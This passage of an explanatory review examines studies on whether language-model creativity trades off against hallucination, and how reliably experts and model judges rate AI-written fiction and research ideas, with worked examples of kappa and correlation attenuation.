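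*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* also found little sign of a trade-off. It tested 63 pairings of a type of imagination with a type of hallucination across 79 models. After strict statistical corrections, including one for general ability, 23 pairings remained, and in 22 of them the more imaginative models hallucinated less. But this comparison is between models. A good model can be both more imaginative and more accurate than a bad one, even if each model becomes less accurate when pushed to be more creative. Three other studies changed how individual models work.

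A language model passes text through a stack of layers and normally picks the next token only after the last layer. *Shakespearean Sparks* (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025) also took answers from earlier layers. The study used four Llama models and trivia questions with at least three accepted answers, and collected 50 answers to each question from each layer it tested.

Hallucination was the share of wrong answers, and creativity was the number of clearly different correct answers. In an invented example, a model at low temperature gives the same correct answer 45 times and a wrong one 5 times, so it scores 10% for hallucination and 1 for creativity. At a higher temperature, it gives three different correct answers a total of 35 times and wrong ones 15 times, so hallucination rises to 30% and creativity to 3.

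He and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3 8B when they raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0. Larger models also scored higher on both measures. But the last layer wasn't always the best compromise. In Llama 2 7B, layer 8 of 32 had a good balance at both temperatures and on both sets of questions.

These results show that more random choices lead to more variety and more mistakes. They can't show that a mistake is ever creative, because a wrong answer never counts toward the creativity score. The score also measures a very limited kind of variety. If a question's accepted answers include both "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens", a model could score higher by using both names for the same man. He and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of creativity is narrow and doesn't fully cover originality in open-ended tasks.

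**Reducing hallucination in three ways.** Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, applied three known methods of reducing hallucination to models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They expected all three to reduce creativity, but the effects differed:

| Method | How it works | Effect on creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft | Higher in most models, by up to about 12.5% |
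| DoLa | When the model picks a token, the method subtracts an earlier layer's predictions from the last layer's | Slightly lower in most models, by up to about 8% |
| Retrieval | The model first receives documents related to the task | Little change, between about −5% and +3% |

Banerjee and colleagues measured creativity with programming problems and short stories. Whether or not a program worked, its score was the share of its techniques that didn't appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem. If a program used four techniques and one was missing from the human solutions, it scored 0.25. A story scored higher the less it repeated sequences of two to four words, so a page of random words would score extremely high.

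Retrieval had little effect, perhaps because the documents were mostly programming tutorials and rarely matched the problems. Banerjee and colleagues didn't use retrieval for stories, since there is no obvious collection of documents to retrieve from.

The main weakness of these experiments is that Banerjee and colleagues didn't measure hallucination. They assumed that methods known to reduce it elsewhere would also reduce it here, but programs and made-up stories contain few facts to get wrong. The study is good evidence that some methods of reducing hallucination don't reduce variety, but much weaker evidence about how variety relates to error, because nobody knows how many errors each method prevented.

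Banerjee and colleagues also adapted DoLa to strengthen the layers most associated with creative output and weaken those least associated with it. This raised the creativity scores of Llama and Qwen models without reducing their ability to solve problems correctly or follow the constraints of a story. They did not measure factual accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether creativity can be separated from factual error.

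The strongest evidence for a trade-off comes from *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026), in which Glazer, Orgad and colleagues changed the internal workings of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They counted a wrong short answer to a factual question as a hallucination. They measured creativity mainly by "surprise", the average difference in meaning between neighboring sentences in a story of at most five sentences. GPT-4 gave a second creativity score to stories written under many constraints.

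Glazer and colleagues ablated small parts of a model one at a time, replacing each part's output with its average. They then took the ten parts whose ablation lowered creativity scores most and tested the model on factual questions with each one ablated. Several of these ablations improved accuracy well beyond the results for 200 randomly chosen parts. General damage probably doesn't explain this, since the model became more accurate and still wrote fluent text.

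The other experiment used steering, which pushes a model's internal state in a chosen direction. Glazer and colleagues had each model write stories from 50 sets of three words, once with a prompt that ruled out the obvious plot and once with a plain prompt. The average difference between the model's internal states in the two cases gave them a "creativity direction", $v$. They then added a multiple of it to the model's state $h$ at every token:

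$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model toward creativity, and a negative one pushes it away. As $\alpha$ went from −2 to 2, one model's accuracy on trivia fell from 54.2% to 44.0%, while its surprise score rose from 0.039 to 0.057. The other model's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 33.8%, and its surprise score rose from 0.058 to 0.083.

The relationship wasn't perfectly regular. With $\alpha$ at 1.5, both models were less accurate than without steering, by 3.1 and 6.7 percentage points, but their stories were also slightly less surprising. So steering can add errors without adding surprise, although the differences in surprise are small enough that they may be noise.

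Glazer and colleagues also computed a "hallucination direction" from the difference between wrong and correct trivia answers. Its cosine similarity to the creativity direction was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. They compared both with a third direction, from negative to positive film reviews. In Llama, this direction was nearly unrelated to the other two (−0.07 and −0.13). In Qwen, the similarities were −0.46 and −0.39, which are large for a space with thousands of dimensions. At least part of the similarity between the hallucination and creativity directions in Qwen may therefore come from something all three directions share, such as tone.

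### What trivia and surprise leave undecided

All three studies use measures that are easy to compute, but none of them looks for errors and good ideas in the same piece of writing:

| Study | What stood in for hallucination | What stood in for creativity | Could a false answer count as creative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Wrong trivia answers | Number of different correct trivia answers | No |
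| Banerjee and colleagues | Nothing measured, only the use of a method meant to reduce it | Unusual programming techniques, unrepeated phrases in stories | A program that didn't work could |
| Glazer and colleagues | Wrong short answers to factual questions | Surprise in short stories, GPT-4's ratings of constrained stories | Not tested, because the questions and the stories were separate tasks |

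Errors in trivia have no use, unlike the valuable hallucinations that Chen and Wang describe. In one case from Glazer and colleagues, Llama wrote 1009 in Roman numerals as CIX, and disabling a creativity-related part of the model corrected this to MIX. In another, the corrected answer placed the largest volcano in the solar system on Mars instead of Venus.

Surprise has the opposite problem, because text without good ideas can also score highly. A story that moves from a funeral to a submarine to a soup recipe would do so whether or not anyone wanted to read it. Glazer and colleagues cite earlier work in which surprise correlated well with experts' judgements of creativity, so it is a reasonable measure for short stories. It suits scientific hypotheses much less well, because a hypothesis should usually follow closely from the sentences that explain it.

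A general tendency toward unconventional choices could explain many of these results. Such choices make a story more surprising, but they hurt on trivia questions, where the correct answer is usually the conventional one. If some parts of a model make it less conventional in general, disabling them would improve its trivia scores and make its stories duller. That trade-off would matter to anyone who uses one setting for both tasks, but it wouldn't mean that a model has to invent facts to propose a good experiment. Glazer and colleagues leave open whether similar trade-offs occur in scientific work, and suggest that future models might separate creative and factual modes.

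They also call the trade-off a structural property of how current models work, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from two fairly small models. As of late 2026, the best models are far more capable than either, and nobody has repeated these experiments on them.

A more direct test would use research proposals of a few pages, long enough to contain both checkable claims and conjectures. One group of reviewers would check the claims against published papers. Another group, who didn't know the results, would rate how useful the conjectures were. Someone would then correct every false claim, changing as little else as possible, and a new group would rate the corrected proposals.

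If the ratings stayed the same after the errors were corrected, the errors had contributed nothing, and a developer could try to remove them without fear of losing the ideas. If the ratings fell, the reviewers would have to look at why. A conjecture that seems worthless without its false premise probably only looked good because of the error. The interesting cases would be those in which the corrected proposal was duller but an experiment based on the original worked anyway, as Columbus's voyage did.

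## Expert judgement and the models that stand in for it

Someone who wants to know whether a research proposal is worth pursuing, or a story worth reading, usually asks an expert. But experts are slow and expensive, and they often disagree, so researchers increasingly use a model as the judge instead.

### What experts can judge

Suppose the octopus proposal gives the right lifespan, so all its checkable claims are true. A factual-consistency detector would have nothing to flag, but a biologist might still object that the answer wouldn't change anything (significance) or that octopus nerves are unlikely to work that way (plausibility).

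In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), researchers who reviewed AI-written proposals raised many objections of this kind. One pointed out that a dataset chosen for a question-answering experiment contained only statements. Another noted that one step, further training a model with 176 billion parameters, would need a great many processors. These objections concern plans, which aren't claims that can be checked.

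Experts can also judge craft. In *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), a lecturer in creative writing read an AI-written scene in which two characters discuss their relationship by saying exactly what they feel. He thought the lines worked only as "clumsy exposition directed at the reader", because people don't talk to each other like that. A consistency checker would pass the scene because it contains no contradictions.

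### How much raters agree

If a second expert would have given a very different rating, the first one's rating isn't worth much as a measurement. The obvious check is to count how often two raters agree, but that number is misleading when most texts get the same label. Suppose two raters each flag 10 of 100 texts as hallucinated, and 5 of the flagged texts are the same:

| | Rater B flags it | Rater B doesn't | Total |
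|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A flags it** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Rater A doesn't** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 texts, which sounds excellent. But two raters who each flagged 10 texts at random would agree on about 82, since $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$. Kappa compares the improvement over chance with the largest improvement possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

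The low value makes sense, because when one rater flags a text, the other flags it only half the time.

Nearly the same percentage agreement can come with a much higher kappa. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model judge and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 yes-or-no items, with a kappa of 0.76. Chance agreement, calculated from those two figures, would have been only about 55%, so the yes and no labels must have been much more evenly split.

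Many researchers don't publish an agreement figure. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, examined 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024 and found that 27 gave none. They classed agreement as high in 20 of the other 37, medium in 15 and low in 2. Low agreement is probably more common than that, since researchers who find it have a reason to leave it out.

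The survey also shows that "human evaluation" can refer to many different practices. Students and crowd workers were the most common annotators, followed closely by experts. Nineteen of the evaluations named no required qualifications, and 16 required knowledge of the subject. Researchers described their guidelines in 46 cases but gave examples in only six, and in 22 they reported some form of quality control, such as a pilot study. In 11 evaluations, it was unclear what the annotators had checked the text against. Five didn't define hallucination, and under one definition, gibberish got the same label as a text with a single mistake.

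### Why raters disagree

Low agreement can come from carelessness, from differing definitions or from differences of taste. Suppose two readers grade the novel about Clara on the Titanic:

- One reader skims chapter 6 and doesn't notice that Clara, an only child, now has a brother. That is carelessness.
- Both notice the ghost at noon, but one thinks "error" means only a mistake about real history. They are using different definitions.
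- Both see that the ending leaves Clara's fate open. One finds this haunting and the other finds it annoying, which is a matter of taste.

Researchers can often tell whether readers disagree because of carelessness, different definitions or taste. A careless reader who grades some chapters twice will tend to give different answers. Asking readers to write down their reasons will show whether they understand a term differently. If they do, clearer guidelines can help, as they did for the annotators of PRISM. If readers give stable ratings and share a definition but still disagree, the remaining difference is probably taste. An evaluator should report it, because an average of 3 out of 5 could describe a story that everyone finds mediocre or one that half the readers love. Schmidtová and colleagues similarly ask journal reviewers not to reject a paper just because its annotators disagreed.

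Readers can agree on total scores and still disagree about what makes writing good. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers graded Korean essays by students and by four models, and all three gave every model a higher average total than the students. But they ranked the models differently and agreed less about creativity and natural phrasing than about the total. On one criterion, one reader scored every model above the students and another scored every model below them.

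Consistent ratings can also be wrong. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) had 193 people with no professional AI experience rate chatbots on ten statements about reliability. Their ratings on the ten statements were highly consistent with each other, but nobody checked whether the chatbots' answers were true. Müller and colleagues stress that the scale measures only perceived reliability, so a chatbot that gave false but convincing answers might score very well.

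### Fiction

The test in *Art or Artifice?* is the best-known attempt to turn literary judgement into a measurement. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues based it on the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, a psychological test that asks people, for example, to think of unusual uses for an object. With eight creative writing experts, they wrote 14 yes-or-no questions about a finished story, on topics such as its pacing, its ending, the originality of its theme and whether its dialogue has subtext.

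GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote 12 stories based on one-sentence plot summaries of 12 stories from *The New Yorker*, at about the same length as the originals. Ten new experts then graded all 48 stories without being told who wrote them, with three experts grading each story. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, compared with 30.0% for Claude, 27.9% for GPT-4 and 8.7% for GPT-3.5.

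The experts agreed moderately on individual questions, with an average kappa of 0.41. Surprisingly, they agreed most about originality of theme and about subtext (0.66 for both) and least about whether the story was coherent (0.27, tied with one other question). Their total scores correlated more strongly, at 0.69. But two experts can both give a story 7 out of 14 without agreeing on any question, if one passes it on the first seven and the other on the last seven. The wide gap in quality between the professional and AI stories probably also raised the correlation, so stories of similar quality would be a harder test.

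The questions also reflect the experts' taste. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues acknowledge a bias toward Western literary fiction, and their question about endings could penalize a writer who deliberately withholds a resolution.

The same three models then answered the 14 questions themselves. Their average kappa with the experts' majority verdict was between −0.01 and 0.04, so they did no better than chance. These models are now very old, so the result shows only how poorly models judged fiction in 2023.

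**Experts and lay readers.** In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked whether general readers share experts' taste. AI models and graduates of creative writing programs wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 famous authors. Then 28 readers with the same training as the graduates and 516 college-educated general readers saw pairs of passages, one by a human and one by AI, and chose the better one without knowing which was which.

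| How the AI was prepared | Experts who preferred the AI's writing | Lay readers who preferred the AI's writing |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples in the prompt | about 27% | about 57% |
| Extra training on the author's complete works | 58% | 70% |

(The published odds ratios imply the figures in the first row.)

The two groups had opposite preferences about ordinary AI prose, so an evaluator who hired only one group would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one it was. The experts' preference reversed once training had removed most of the clichés, so it wasn't a fixed dislike of AI. One weakness is that the expert readers had also written the human passages. They never judged their own, but they may share a style.

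On the quality of ordinary AI prose, agreement (kappa) was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the lay readers. The lay readers' preference for AI prose was still real. If each of 516 people leans slightly toward it, any two will often disagree about a given pair of texts, but the group's overall preference will be clear.

Newer model judges are better at predicting which stories people like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested model judges on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, matched readers' preferences in 73% of pairs, and models trained for the task reached 78%.

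*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could pick the preferred story out of four. GPT-4o, the best existing judge, was right 66.3% of the time. This may be a better result than the one from the two-story test, because guessing is right 25% of the time with four stories and 50% with two. However, other language models had chosen most of the preferred stories by vote before people checked the choices, so the labels may favor stories that models tend to pick. Neither test is strong evidence about expert taste, since Reddit votes measure popularity.

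A test on more recent stories was much less encouraging. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 human stories from Reddit with 100 stories by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. People rated the two groups almost equally creative, at 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI ones. A model judge's scores averaged 4.90 for the human stories, and it gave every AI story a 5. Among the human stories, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and people's was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

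The same ratings weaken the case for some automatic measures of creativity. People rated stories as slightly less creative when the sentences differed more in meaning, although Glazer and colleagues used a similar measure as a sign of creativity. Tutone and colleagues tested only one model as a judge, an open one, and a stronger model might have done better.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

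An evaluator can eventually find out whether experts judged a research idea correctly. In their 2024 study, Si, Yang and Hashimoto had 49 researchers each write an idea for prompting language models better, and had an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ideas on the same topics. In a third condition, a person picked the ideas from the AI system's output. In 298 blind reviews, 79 researchers rated the AI's ideas more novel than the human ideas (5.64 versus 4.84 out of 10) and about equally feasible.

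This was an impressive result for a 2024 model, but it may slightly overstate the AI's ability. The human writers said their idea was, on average, only in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The AI's proposals were also about 30% longer, which may have made them seem more thorough.

The reviewers also often disagreed with each other. The researchers repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's ratings to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half's ratings agreed. They agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Reviewers of finished papers at two AI conferences agreed more often on the same measure, at 66.0% and 71.9%, probably because they could see results.

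In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the AI. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the main method. A new group of 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

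| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. They ended up slightly behind the human ideas, although with 43 ideas that difference could be chance. The statistical evidence that the AI ideas dropped more than the human ideas is much stronger.

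Reviewers had partly rated the ideas on what would happen if they worked. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Carrying out the ideas also exposed practical problems. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Six others included studies with human participants or raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusion.

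Scores given before the work hardly predicted scores given afterward. For the overall score, the correlation was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ones. For excitement, the correlation among AI ideas was −0.32, so the AI ideas that most excited reviewers beforehand may even have tended to score lower on excitement afterward.

These correlations are very uncertain, though. With 24 ideas, a result of −0.09 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.48 to 0.32. Noisy ratings also hide real relationships. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the scores before and after (the share of their variation that isn't noise), then

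$$r_\text{observed} = r_\text{true} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2}.$$

With reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, for instance, even a perfect relationship would produce an observed correlation of only 0.39. So the follow-up is good evidence that a few reviews of an untested idea poorly predict how it will turn out, and that reviewers overrated this AI system's ideas in particular, but it doesn't show that experts can't recognize a promising idea. All of the ideas were also about prompting, and reviewers may predict results better in fields with more settled theory.

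### Biases of model judges

Averaging many human ratings removes much of the random disagreement, but not a bias that all the raters share. According to the 2024 study, replacing reviewers with a model risks "trading variance for bias", because a model can be very consistent while responding to the wrong features of a text.

**Self-preference** is a judge's tendency to favor its own writing, or writing like its own. The judge that Tutone and colleagues tested didn't know which stories were by AI, so it must have been responding to the text. Existing judges in StoryAlign also tended to choose AI stories over human ones. Self-preference is a serious problem when comparing AI writing with human writing, but a smaller one when comparing two drafts by the same model.

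Leniency is easier to correct if it is uniform. If a judge gives every story one point too many, subtracting a point fixes the average. But if it gives 100 stories the same perfect score, those scores can't be used to rank them. Leniency also depends on the task. For example, GPT 5.1 was too strict when it checked science stories against their source papers.

**Length and position** can also affect a verdict. *SAGE* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers and for answers in a particular position among the known biases of model judges. An evaluator can correct for position by running each comparison twice, with the texts swapped the second time. Length is harder to correct for because a longer answer is sometimes better. People also tend to favor longer answers, and for *Art or Artifice?* the researchers kept lengthening the AI stories until each was within 200 words of the human one.

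**Wording** may matter too. In the 2024 study of research ideas, GPT-4o identified the ideas that reviewers liked in 50.0% of cases when it scored ideas one by one and in 45.0% when it compared them in pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with pairs, rising from 51.7% to 53.3%. All four scores are multiples of 1/60, so the test probably contained about 60 ideas, far too few for such differences to mean much. For the same reason, Claude's 53.3% wasn't clearly worse than the reviewers' own 56.1%. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model's ratings stayed stable when researchers changed the format of the prompt, so sensitivity to wording isn't inevitable, though it is worth testing for.

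Using several model judges doesn't help if they share a bias. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), two models judging literature reviews agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every criterion, even those on which they matched the experts poorly. They probably agreed because both gave too much weight to smooth prose and neat formatting and too little to whether the cited papers supported the text. HIC-Bench averages the scores of two model judges, so its check against human reviewers matters more than any agreement between the two judges.

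Judges can also weight criteria wrongly. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a study in which AI-written reviews of papers focused on technical validity and discussed novelty less than expert reviews did. Such a judge would underrate new but rough ideas the most.

A model may contain some of the information needed to judge a text even when the score it gives is inaccurate. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two judges' fluency scores with experts' scores and found agreement below zero, which is worse than chance. A simple program trained to predict the experts' scores from the judges' internal numbers reached agreement between 0.42 and 0.60. Part of the problem may therefore be how a model turns its reading into a number from 1 to 5.

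### Checklists written by experts

An evaluator can write a rubric, which is a list of specific requirements, and ask a judge whether a text meets each one instead of asking how good the text is. A rubric for the octopus proposal might include "states how many octopuses the experiment needs" and "explains how the researchers will keep the other seven arms away from the training tiles". Experts do the difficult thinking once, when they write the rubric, and a model can then apply it thousands of times.

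Raters can agree very well about such items. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI systems that write professional research reports, ten annotators with PhD-level training judged whether a report satisfied, partially satisfied or did not satisfy a requirement, for 3,695 report-requirement pairs. Their kappa was 0.841 before they discussed any differences. The pairs came from only 12 reports, but each report was from a different field.

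Model judges can apply a good rubric nearly as well as people can. *FinTrace* (2026) describes nine rubrics that researchers drafted with finance experts to grade how AI agents carry out financial tasks. On the measures the researchers tested, a model judge's agreement with the average of two human annotators ranged from 0.631 to 0.857 in weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

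Other agreement figures are weaker evidence than they seem. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators called 97.5% of a judge's rubric scores reasonable, but they had already seen each score and the judge's explanation for it. People may accept a score of 3 as reasonable when they would have given a 4 on their own. In an independent check, annotators score the text before seeing the judge's score.

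Yes-or-no questions alone don't produce high agreement. *Art or Artifice?* also used a rubric, with 14 such questions, but the experts' average kappa was only 0.41. The difference is probably how concrete the items are. Any careful reader can see whether a proposal states the number of octopuses, whereas "Is the theme original?" leaves most of the judgement to the reader. Making every item concrete would raise agreement, but the rubric might then measure only what is easy to agree on. A proposal could state its sample size, budget and schedule and still address a question nobody cares about. A rubric also gives no credit for virtues its writers didn't think of, which is a drawback when the text is meant to be new.

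### When a model can stand in for an expert

The strongest practical argument for model judges is that they are much cheaper than experts. Running Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge for DRBench Pro cost about 27 cents per report, or $629 for all 2,304. Grading one short story for *Art or Artifice?* took an expert about half an hour and cost $20, and each review of a finished project for the 2025 follow-up cost $50. The tasks differ, but not enough to explain a gap this large. At these prices, a developer can afford to test every new version of a writing system with a model, but seldom with experts.

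Models can also be more consistent. *SAGE* reports that when GPT-5-mini graded literary texts in several rounds, its grades agreed more than 94% of the time. This consistency is useful for tracking small changes, but it doesn't show that the grades are accurate, because a judge that always preferred the longer text would be just as consistent.

On some scientific tasks, strong AI judges now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-written research ideas without knowing which system had produced them. Averaged over six criteria, including novelty and importance, the experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.59 with those of GPT-6 Astra. The correlation was 0.43 for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, so some of the poor results for older judges seem to reflect weak models rather than a permanent limit.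 The exception was soundness, on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other. The experts also agreed with each other least on this criterion.

A model judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate training compared pairs of AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual participant 68% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 58% of the time. The study used only 10 pairs, so the judge's true agreement rate could be between 54% and 80%.

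This doesn't have to mean that the judge is wiser than the experts. Suppose each expert independently reaches the majority's verdict 70% of the time. Two experts then agree when both match the majority or both depart from it:

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

A judge that always matched the majority would agree with a single expert 70% of the time. This would be higher than the experts' agreement with each other, but only because the judge is less noisy. A panel of five experts would remove much of the same noise, so comparing the judge with a panel is a fairer test.

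Average scores are also much more reliable than single ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two experts and a model judge scored how well AI systems predicted the results of experiments. When scores were averaged for each system, the judge's rankings of the systems correlated with the two experts' at 0.86 and 0.92, close to the 0.94 between the experts. On individual answers, the correlations were only 0.59 and 0.72, about the same as the 0.65 between the experts. A model judge may therefore be good enough to choose the better of two idea-writing systems but not to decide which single idea a laboratory should fund.

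By these figures, an expert judging a single idea is no more reliable, and a judge trained or selected to match experts will also repeat their mistakes. A model that matched the reviewers in the 2024 study perfectly would have recommended the AI ideas whose scores fell furthest once somebody tried them. For ideas that people can test, the result of the experiment is a better target for a judge.
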